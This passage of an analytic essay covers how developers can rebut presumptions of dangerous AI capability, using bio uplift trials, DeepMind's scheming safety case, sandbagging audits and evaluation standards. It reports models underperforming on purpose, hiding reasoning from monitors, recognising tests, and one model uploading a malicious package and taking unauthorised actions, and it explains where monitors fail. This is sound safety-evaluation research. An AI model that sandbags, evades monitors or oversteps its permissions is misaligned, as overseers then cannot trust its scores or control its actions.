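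It didn't rule out every effect that would matter. If 1,000 novices attempted these tasks, a gain of 7 percentage points would mean 70 more successes. AI also seemed to help with growing cells, which 69% of the people with AI managed, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it was larger, and statistically significant, among those who attended nearly every session. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

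The participants weren't especially good at using AI. About 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In the computer-based study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials, which a real attacker would have to do.

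The trial also bears on presumptions then in force. The participants had Claude Opus 4 from the start, without the filters that Anthropic had added because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous. For the last two weeks they also had GPT-5, which OpenAI was treating as High. Even with these models, they were no more likely to finish the core tasks. This is some evidence that the companies had been more cautious about novices than they needed to be, but the trial excluded trained biologists.

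Neither company had committed to dropping safeguards after such a result. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then both companies had released stronger models.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

Google DeepMind's argument concerned a different danger. In a May 2025 paper, it set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument deliberately avoids the harder question of what the model's aims are. It goes roughly like this:

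1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a finite set of tests can support the second premise. The model could fail either kind of test and still be cleared, so DeepMind had two chances to make its case.

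Six reviewers spent about four person-months looking for flaws in DeepMind's argument that its model was incapable of scheming (Barrett et al., 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning and tests, and called the argument unusually explicit. They also found that its headline claim was broader than the argument. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, with no mention of scheming. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" means deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

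The first premise was the weakest part of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of human staff has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled to succeed. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. DeepMind acknowledged that a company might oversee AI less closely than it oversees people. The reviewers also pointed out that whoever deploys a model may give it information about its situation, which makes it less important whether the model could have worked this out for itself.

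They offered two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which involved anyone hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

These examples are stronger evidence against the headline claim than against the narrower claim about scheming. A misaligned model that tried to cause such a failure would still have to get its work approved, so it would need some stealth, though the accidents suggest it might need less than DeepMind assumed. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

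DeepMind used 11 tasks to test situational awareness, but nine followed the same pattern, and the reviewers thought the set amounted to about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests very informative. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the behaviours DeepMind had tested, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging.

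Some of the reviewers' demands would be very hard to meet. Their framework, Assurance 2.0, comes from industries such as aviation and aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They note that developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, a developer relying on tests alone would need about 3 billion independent attempts without a failure. The reviewers accept that no known method of testing from the outside can show this, and want developers to combine tests with other evidence, such as how they built the system and who oversees it. If a regulator demanded that standard before every release, critics would be right that the presumption could not be rebutted in practice.

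DeepMind's case looks incomplete even without a billion-to-one standard, however. DeepMind didn't define severe harm or name the part of the company that would use the model, though it could have done both without running another test. It is also unclear whether DeepMind relied on the argument when it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research.

### The three attempts compared

| | OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Laboratory trial | DeepMind's inability argument |
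|---|---|---|---|
| Was the claim bounded? | Yes: a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, in two areas | Yes: novices, eight weeks, mid-2025 models | Partly: one model and one kind of danger, but no definition of severe harm |
| Was the threshold fixed beforehand? | OpenAI says so for biology, but keeps it secret | The researchers registered the main outcome, but not how large an effect would be dangerous | DeepMind set pass marks; the reviewers thought one was arbitrary |
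| Was there a positive control? | Only for removing refusals | No | People attempted the stealth tasks, but there were few of them and their scores varied widely |
| Who checked? | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, before release | Staff who didn't know which participants had AI assessed the results | Six outside reviewers, 11 months later |
| How soon did it go out of date? | The list of rival open models changed during the study | Developers released four leading models during the trial | DeepMind expected it to cover successors for four months |

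The gpt-oss study is the strongest rebuttal of the three, mainly because OpenAI made a serious attempt to produce the capability it was looking for. Scores on the long written answers rose from zero to above expert level, which shows that the method could uncover knowledge hidden behind refusals and is a useful positive control for that one kind of hidden capability. It doesn't show that the tests would detect a model just above the High threshold. OpenAI had no model known to be High in biology to check this with, because it had only presumed that ChatGPT Agent was High.

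The laboratory trial would have been better controlled with a third group working with an experienced biologist, which could have shown whether eight weeks was long enough for good help to make a difference. Without that group, the low completion rate could mean that AI didn't help much or that the tasks were too hard for almost any help to show. The apparent gains in growing cells suggest that the trial could detect help on an easier task.

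Timing is a problem for all three. The review of DeepMind's argument came out about seven months after the argument's expiry date. A laboratory trial takes much longer than the few days or weeks that companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial's $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle than the year of work it took a team of four. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than those tests suggested, its developer can strengthen the safeguards.

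OpenAI can't do that for gpt-oss. METR notes that the study also left out attackers with larger budgets, and companies that might improve the model's abilities for innocent reasons. For example, a biology start-up could pay for extensive retraining and publish the retrained model, which an attacker who couldn't afford that work could then download for free.

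## What if the model hides what it can do?

A developer can train its model on the dangerous task, raise the token limit and hire good specialists, but it is still assuming that the model tries to succeed. If the model might be sandbagging, a null result could mean either that it can't do the task or that it deliberately underperformed. Repeating the test doesn't settle which, because a model that held back the first time will probably do so again.

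A model can sandbag, meaning it scores below its ability on tests, with or without intending to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes. A model might work out what evaluators will do with a high score and avoid getting one. A dishonest developer might train it to fail a regulator's tests. It could also happen by accident, if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only makes it harder to bring out, or trains a model to stop refusing and gets poor answers instead.

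Strategic hiding depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that couldn't tell tests from ordinary use would have to do badly all the time to hide a capability. An attacker would then get the same poor answers as the evaluators, unless he found a way to unlock the hidden capability.

### Where more testing stops helping

Take again a model with a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a careful test with a 90% chance of detecting it. A null result lowers the 20% to 2.4%, but only if the model cooperates. Write *h* for the probability that a model with the capability would hide it throughout testing, and *d* for the chance that one test detects the capability in a model that isn't hiding it. The probability that a capable model gets through *n* independent tests is then

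*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

More tests shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The table gives the chance that the model has the capability after every test has found nothing:

| Chance that a capable model hides (*h*) | After one test | After two | After any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 0.25% | Approaches 0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | Never below 1.2% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.7% | Never below 2.4% |
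| 50% | 12.1% | 11.2% | Never below 11.1% |

In the $10 million example, safeguards stopped being worthwhile when the probability fell below 1%. No amount of this testing can bring the probability that low unless *h* is below about 4%. The likelihood ratio can't fall below *h* either, so a developer that needs a ratio of 1/100 must first have some other reason to think that the chance of hiding is 1% or less.

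When *h* is 10%, a null result on one test still cuts the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 4.5%. But the chance that the model has the capability and is hiding it rises slightly, from 2% to 2.4%, which is more than half of the remaining 4.5%. This may be why a null result can seem to confirm a suspicious person's fear that the model is hiding something.

### Models built to underperform

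Researchers study hiding by building models known to hide an ability, which serve as positive controls. The usual design is a password-locked model, which does badly at a task unless the prompt contains a secret password. The researchers can use the password to see what the model can do, while another team tries to recover the ability without it.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024, and Hofstätter and colleagues did so in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Taylor and colleagues, both studies found that further training on a few correct examples was an effective way to recover the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues also recovered some of it by training models to stop refusing.

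Most studies of this kind tested whether an ability known to be there could be recovered. An evaluator with a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to recover, and may accuse a model that is doing its best. To test whether evaluators can tell the difference, Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR AI and Anthropic held an auditing game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless. The red team gave some of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. A blue team of similar size had to find the sandbaggers using the models' weights and their scores on tests that included coding, science questions and hacking.

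| Round | Blue team's methods | Time, in person-hours | Sandbaggers caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with easier models | Reading transcripts, trying prompts | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, first phase | The same, plus readings of the models' internal activity | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, second phase | Further training allowed | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team wrote that it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. The team had flagged every harmless model and only half of the sandbaggers, so every model it did not flag was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the rules probably encouraged the team to overstate its confidence, because it could win only by rating the sandbaggers at least 90% likely to be sandbagging.

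Some harmless models raised false alarms. An AI tool for reading transcripts flagged one model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because a score so close to 50% might be a deliberate attempt to look average. Another harmless model, Yew, was a copy of a small public model that the red team had padded to look bigger. It kept repeating commands that had already failed. The blue team took this for sandbagging because it expected a model of that size to do better, but Yew wasn't very good. The team also tried many prompts to bring out hidden ability, but apparently random prompts raised the scores of harmless models too.

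### One correct example

Further training worked much better. In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained a model on a single correct solution to a task, then tested the model again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak, the other sandbagger, was underperforming. When the researchers tried it after the game, training on one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

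The method recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers. This is encouraging, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, and the red team had built both models from the same original. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model might resist the training, or behave well during it and still sandbag elsewhere. It might also be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing about which answers to spoil.

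The example had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually improved it on others, but training Oak on reasoning questions didn't improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing didn't help either. Their refusals fell almost to zero, but their scores got worse on most tests. This training worked better in earlier studies, perhaps because they used material closer to the tests. Many developers judge what a model can do mainly by testing a version that doesn't refuse, but that version may answer every question and still perform below its ability.

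A jump in the score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. One harmless model gained 10 points on science questions from a single example, and Oak gained far more from training than the 13 points its password unlocked. Training is therefore a poor way to detect sandbagging. But a developer deciding whether a model is below a threshold needs only the score after training, and can leave open why the earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, since removing sandbagging seems easier than detecting it.

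This also strengthens OpenAI's gpt-oss study, because training the model on biology and hacking tasks would probably have removed much of any sandbagging.

For some dangerous tasks, developers have no correct examples to train the model on. A months-long research project has no answer key, and a developer may not want to write out a working solution to a weapons problem. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge results, but it can't reward a success the model never produces, so a model could keep its ability hidden by failing every time.

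Newer methods change a model's internal activity directly instead of training it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering 90% to 101% of the hidden ability on held-out questions, and matching the results of further training across eleven password-locked models. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that these methods need the model's weights, and that anyone who has those can already train the model. Evidence from inside the network may also help detect sandbagging, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that current probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

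### Astra on instruction

Researchers trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, but GPT-6 Astra can do it when asked. OpenAI gave Astra 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and told it to do badly, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On 50 software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

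OpenAI also tested the first layer of its general production monitoring system. On the multiple-choice questions, that layer caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model, even when the models weren't trying to hide it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

The 11% figure may make detection look slightly harder than it is, because it counts individual answers rather than whole tests. A 16-point drop on 400 questions is about 64 deliberately wrong answers. A monitor that caught a tenth of them would flag about six, which could be enough to alert a reviewer if the monitor rarely flagged honest mistakes. This reasoning does not apply to the software tasks, where the detection rate was zero.

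OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade its monitors. They show what Astra can do, but give little evidence of what it would do unprompted. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to hide, the monitor caught its sandbagging about as often as before. But in a separate hacking test, the same kind of warning alone made Astra's attacks harder to spot from its reasoning.

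A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one of those attacks. Seeing the model's actions helps much less with sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake.

OpenAI found a limit to Astra's ability to hide. When it asked the model to solve long maths problems secretly while writing software, a monitor with a full view of the work always detected it. Astra therefore seems able to hide only what it can do without writing out its reasoning, but that covers more than it used to. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition maths problems that take about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

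One of Astra's real results shows that a low score can be hard to interpret. On a test of predicting which proteins will bind to a target, a possible stepping stone to biological design, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while the more capable Astra scored 0.0%, as did a version of Astra that doesn't refuse. Poor test design is probably a better explanation than sandbagging, but the score alone can't establish that. OpenAI didn't call the result sandbagging and was already retiring the test, partly because some interim versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the software.

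### Does the model know it is a test?

Models now often recognise tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra before its release. In 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but did not consider this substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra suspected a test so often and Apollo had so little time.

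To make its test harder to recognise, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra still wrote that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This check is sensible, but it can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

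What a model writes about whether its situation is real can also mislead. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that it was on the real internet, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the record to make the situation plainer, the model still took offensive actions.

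A related dispute followed a hacking test at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests. The dispute is about conduct rather than capability, but it poses the same difficulty as a null result in a capability test, because both explanations predict the same clean record.

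To settle such arguments, a developer would have to measure how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not doing this. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema says Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

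### Anthropic's case and METR's doubts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The argument's first claim is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, which are, roughly, abilities to do things without their overseers noticing. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong. Models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe", these capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and evaluation awareness might be more common than the company thinks.

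The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests had also saturated. A model that gets nearly full marks on a test isn't hiding much ability there. But the test no longer helps set an upper limit on what the model can do, so the developer has to rely on weaker evidence.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument about misalignment. The researchers agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a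 higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR writes that its conclusions didn't change before publication.

METR's best guess is an inability argument, which sandbagging would undermine. Some evidence for that argument doesn't come from test scores. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, also from METR, observes that current models still seem fairly bad at concealing what they have done. The models in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs. This is only partly reassuring, since nobody would have heard about an incident that left no evidence.

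The argument also weakens as models improve. In November, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's report with much more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

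### Is the suspicion immune to evidence?

Critics of the presumption say that once people suspect a model of hiding its capabilities, no evidence can change their minds. They can attribute a low score to hiding, and if a test for hiding finds nothing, they can say the model hid well enough to pass it. The auditing game supports the critics' claim about how people behave, since a competent team with 160 hours mistakenly saw signs of hiding in three harmless models. A regulator who interpreted results this way would never clear a model.

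OpenAI's results also give some support to the idea that a model could fool the test for hiding. When instructed to, Astra could make its cheating on coding tasks less visible in its reasoning, so a developer might draw the wrong conclusion from a test of how easy Astra is to monitor. But Astra couldn't make the cheating more visible than usual, which it might need to do to win undeserved trust.

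Defenders answer that hiding is a capability that can be tested like any other. The model has to recognise the test, choose which answers to spoil, make the mistakes plausible and leave no trace. Evaluators can ask weaker models to do this and see how badly they fail. The regress then stops at a model too weak to hide anything, and evaluators can work up to stronger models from there. If a model's predecessor couldn't hide even when told to, and the new model is only slightly better at these skills, *h* is probably small.

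The measurements support this for models up to GPT-5.6 Sol. A dedicated monitor nearly always caught Sol's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. But such a limit can disappear quickly. OpenAI measured how often its models could follow instructions about the form of their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, so a developer that assumed Astra would be about as bad at hiding as Sol would have been badly wrong.

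The critics are therefore wrong about weaker models, because a good monitor can find traces of hiding. They are probably also wrong about stronger models on tasks where the developer has correct examples to train on, because that training can remove most sandbagging even if the developer never proves it was there. Their case is much stronger for long, open-ended work by a model as capable as Astra, where neither monitoring nor training is reliable. The experiments so far also measure only how well a model hides when someone makes it hide. The *h* in the calculation depends just as much on how often a model would hide a dangerous capability unprompted, which we can still only guess.

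## What would a finite standard of rebuttal require?

Nobody can yet measure how often a model would hide a dangerous capability unprompted, but a developer can state what it assumes about this and defend the assumption to outsiders. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require the same for every assumption behind a claim that a model is safe. A developer that relies on tests of an existing model makes three:

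- It has considered every way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the tests would also fail at the dangerous task.
- The testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

Forecasts about future models rest on seven assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them. The developer would publish its assumptions and its reasons for them, unless doing so would help attackers, and outside experts would review them. If the experts found the reasons inadequate, development would stop.

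Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is misuse. For a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to justify the second and third. They also want every assumption about a high-risk system to hold with very high probability. For now, their rule would ban any system that might do great harm on its own, so a finite standard is realistic only for misuse.

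### The claim and the threshold

A claim about misuse has to specify the attacker, the attacker's budget and the period it covers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. The example has no time limit, but it needs one because a novice with ten years could become an expert.

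STREAM, written with advice from 23 outside experts, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, and a reader can give a developer's report one point, half a point or nothing for each. The points are for reporting only, so a developer can get full marks for an honest account of a bad test.

Under STREAM, a developer should state which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before testing. In one example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than the real work. A score above 60% wouldn't show that the model has that skill, so the developer would need further tests.

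The developer should also report what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outsider. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a registration protocol for AI evaluations. OpenAI says it had registered its biology thresholds when it cleared gpt-oss, but it wouldn't get full marks under STREAM because it kept the thresholds secret.

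### How hard to look

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the Act.

The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of both missed capabilities and sandbagging. Testers must be at least as skilled as the relevant attackers, and their tools must at least match those that people are expected to use with the model. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. For elicitation, it mentions more computing time, scaffolds, tools, prompts and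 further training, but it lets the developer decide how much of each is enough.

Developers would need to link their elicitation methods to what attackers could do, not just list them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only 50% on this point because the company listed several methods without making that link. AISI distinguishes attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, and a developer could use the same categories to set the effort for each method.

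METR (2024) proposed a stopping rule based on why the model fails. Testers first practise on one set of tasks and sort the failures into spurious ones, such as a refusal, a broken tool, or a model that gives up with most of its budget left, and real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. They may stop improving the set-up once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either every major cause of failure or the five biggest. They then run a separate set of tasks, and either fix any spurious failure that appears or count that run as a success. An outsider can check that the testers followed the rule by reading the record of each failed run.

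This is a better rule than a fixed number of hours because it bases the decision to stop on something a reviewer can see. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. Testers could also follow the rule and stop while new kinds of failure are still appearing, so a standard should add a minimum budget and require that scores have levelled off.

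The EU code also requires tests by outsiders who don't depend on the developer financially or in any other way. A developer that searches early and can't find anyone qualified may go ahead without them, but must treat their absence as a further source of uncertainty.

### Controls and margins

Kaur provides a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each type of harm before using a null result to argue that a model is safe. The fields include what counts as one attempt, the exact number of attempts and harmful results, and how often the same procedure succeeds against a positive control. The developer must also report how often the procedure appears to succeed against a model that lacks the capability. This rate is harder to measure, but a cautious upper limit is enough.

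Kaur writes that developers already have all this information. That is probably true of the counts, but a developer only knows how well its experts do against a control if it has paid them to try.

In the template's last field, the developer says whether the harm may be too rare for affordable testing to rule out. If so, the developer also names the other evidence it relies on.

The safety margin in the EU code must allow for later improvements to the model, incomplete elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and the chance that safeguards fail. The code doesn't set a number, so a developer could choose 2 points or 20, as long as it can defend the choice to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

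McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers predict how much elicitation will improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they publish the weights. In their example, the forecast is that users will raise performance by a factor of about 1.3 within four months, so a developer should treat a model that scores 50 as if it scored 65.

### What reopens the finding

A developer following the EU code must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. It must also update the report if the model gains new tools, further training or more computing time, if a serious incident or near miss occurs, or if testing methods improve materially. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally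 update the report every six months even if none of these events occurs.

These rules work less well for a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the model's owner may update it without notice. A clearance should therefore name the exact version tested and lapse when that version changes.

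### An invented case

Suppose a developer has built Heron, an invented mid-sized model that it will run on its own servers. It wants to release Heron without special biology safeguards. As in the earlier example, safeguards cost $10 million and a wrong release $1 billion, so the probability that Heron is dangerous has to be below 1%. The developer and its reviewers agree to start from 20%. The developer then registers this plan:

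| Part of the standard | Heron's plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Novices with a science degree, $15,000 and six months can't get enough help from Heron to grow a known dangerous virus |
| Threshold | 60% on an unpublished laboratory troubleshooting test, or one success by an expert team |
| Elicitation | Remove refusals, train on correct examples, try three scaffolds, and raise the token budget until scores level off |
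| Independent experts | Five outside teams of three people, with three weeks each and no shared notes |
| Positive control | A larger model that a laboratory trial placed just over the threshold; outside teams succeeded against it nine times out of ten |
| False clearance | Less than a 5% chance that a dangerous model would pass |
| Safety margin | 12 points, the most that anyone later added to the scores of the developer's last eight models |
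| Reopening | After six months, or after any new tool, further training, theft of the weights or better elicitation method |

Heron scores 41 on the written test, or 53 with the margin added, and all five teams fail to find the capability. A team that succeeds nine times out of ten against the control could have a true success rate as low as 61%, so it might miss the capability 39% of the time. All five teams would then miss it 0.39<sup>5</sup>, or 0.9%, of the time.

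The developer also assumes a 2% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability throughout. It argues that training on correct examples removes most sandbagging, and that Heron's predecessor couldn't hide its ability even when told to. The chance of false clearance is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.009, or about 2.9%. If the teams never mistake a failure for a success, the probability that Heron is dangerous falls from 20% to 0.7%, which rebuts the presumption.

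The presumption would have survived if only four teams had finished, because the probability would have been 1.1%. It would also have survived if Heron had scored 50 on the written test, because adding the margin would have raised the score to 62. If the reviewers had put the chance of hiding at 5%, the probability would have been 1.4%, and the developer would have needed better evidence about hiding rather than more teams.

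The result still depends on any such ability in Heron being no harder to find than the control's, and on the margin being large enough. Nobody can be sure of either. If Heron is like the previous eight models, there is about a 1 in 9 chance that somebody will eventually raise its score by more than any of theirs rose.

Four months later, the developer wants to connect Heron to a program that designs proteins. The presumption returns for the connected version until the teams have tested it. The old version remains cleared for two more months.

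### Capabilities nobody tested

Heron's teams tested whether the model could help someone grow a virus, but not whether it could help them release the virus. The presumption that it can help with release therefore stands, and the developer has three ways to rebut it.

One way to rebut the presumption is to test for the capability directly. The test is valid if it resembles the real task, the testers are at least as good as the attacker, and a control shows that they would detect the capability. It fails when a fault in the set-up stops a capable model from succeeding, as probably happened to Palisade's agents in its second hacking contest. A full test may also be ruled out if it would require making a prohibited substance.

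The developer can instead test a simpler skill that the dangerous task depends on, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity. Barnett and Thiergart say this works only if a model can't do the dangerous task without the simpler skill. That condition fails if, for example, a model loses track during a long attack but a person who checks on it every hour could keep it on course. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would lack the simpler skill, a failed test can't lower a 20% probability of danger below about 2.4%.

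The third way is to show that the model is weaker overall than one already cleared. The EU code allows this if the new model scores no higher on tests of general ability and of the particular danger, creates no materially different way of causing harm, and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must know the older model well and add a margin for uncertainty. This route fails when abilities don't rise together. A small model trained heavily on virology papers might be worse than the older model at nearly everything and still be better at helping with a virus. That is why the code requires a test of the particular danger.

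The comparison also depends on how well the older model was assessed. That model must have been through a full assessment, but the code makes an exception for models already on the market when the code was published. If the older model later loses its status as a valid comparison, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time to leave the newer model on the market if people now suspect it could help with a biological weapon.

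A direct test is usually the best choice for a new leading model, because no cleared model is as capable. Comparison with a cleared model suits smaller models and updates. Testing a simpler skill is most useful when the full task is too dangerous or slow to test and the developer can explain why an attacker couldn't work around the model's lack of that skill.

### Dangers nobody has thought of

None of this works for a danger that nobody can identify. METR acknowledged that its 2024 protocol for autonomous systems would not catch other kinds of risk. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to justify the assumption that they had thought of every danger, but requiring them to be certain of it would stop every release.

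A better rule would require a fixed amount of searching, followed by precautions that work against many dangers. The code already requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour before release and monitoring afterwards. As part of that monitoring, developers must generally give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A regulator could also require testers to spend, say, a tenth of their time looking for dangers that aren't on the list. Any danger they find would become a named capability with its own presumption and test.

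If millions of people have used a stronger model for a year without revealing a new kind of danger, a weaker model of the same type probably doesn't have one either. Their experience gives no such reassurance about a much stronger model, so its developer should release it gradually and be able to withdraw it.

### Can a developer stop too early?

Critics can object that "best effort" lets a developer stop as soon as it gets the answer it wants. A model's own judgement is also a poor guide to when to stop. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examined AI agents that tried to exploit software flaws and sometimes restarted from summaries of their earlier work. When a summary included the judgement that a capability was impossible, agents running on DeepSeek later achieved it 10.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% in runs without such a judgement. For MiMo, another model, the figures were 13.7%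 and 28.7%.

These comparisons don't prove that pessimism caused the failures, because the agents may have been more pessimistic in runs that were already going badly. But in 61 cases across the two models, an agent achieved something after declaring it impossible, so testers shouldn't treat such a declaration as a reason to stop.

The developer has less discretion if outside reviewers approve the elicitation list and minimum budget before testing. METR also wants testers to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests that another team try to prove them wrong. A regulator could pay that team a bonus for beating the original score by more than the safety margin, and cancel the clearance if the team succeeded. A developer might still choose a weak list and sympathetic reviewers, so it shouldn't appoint the reviewers.

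### Can small developers afford it?

Heron's five campaigns would take 225 working days of experts' time, which would cost about $340,000 at $1,500 a day. The ten campaigns against the control would cost twice that, bringing the total to about $1 million. A large company would pay that to avoid $10 million of safeguards, but a start-up might not have the money.

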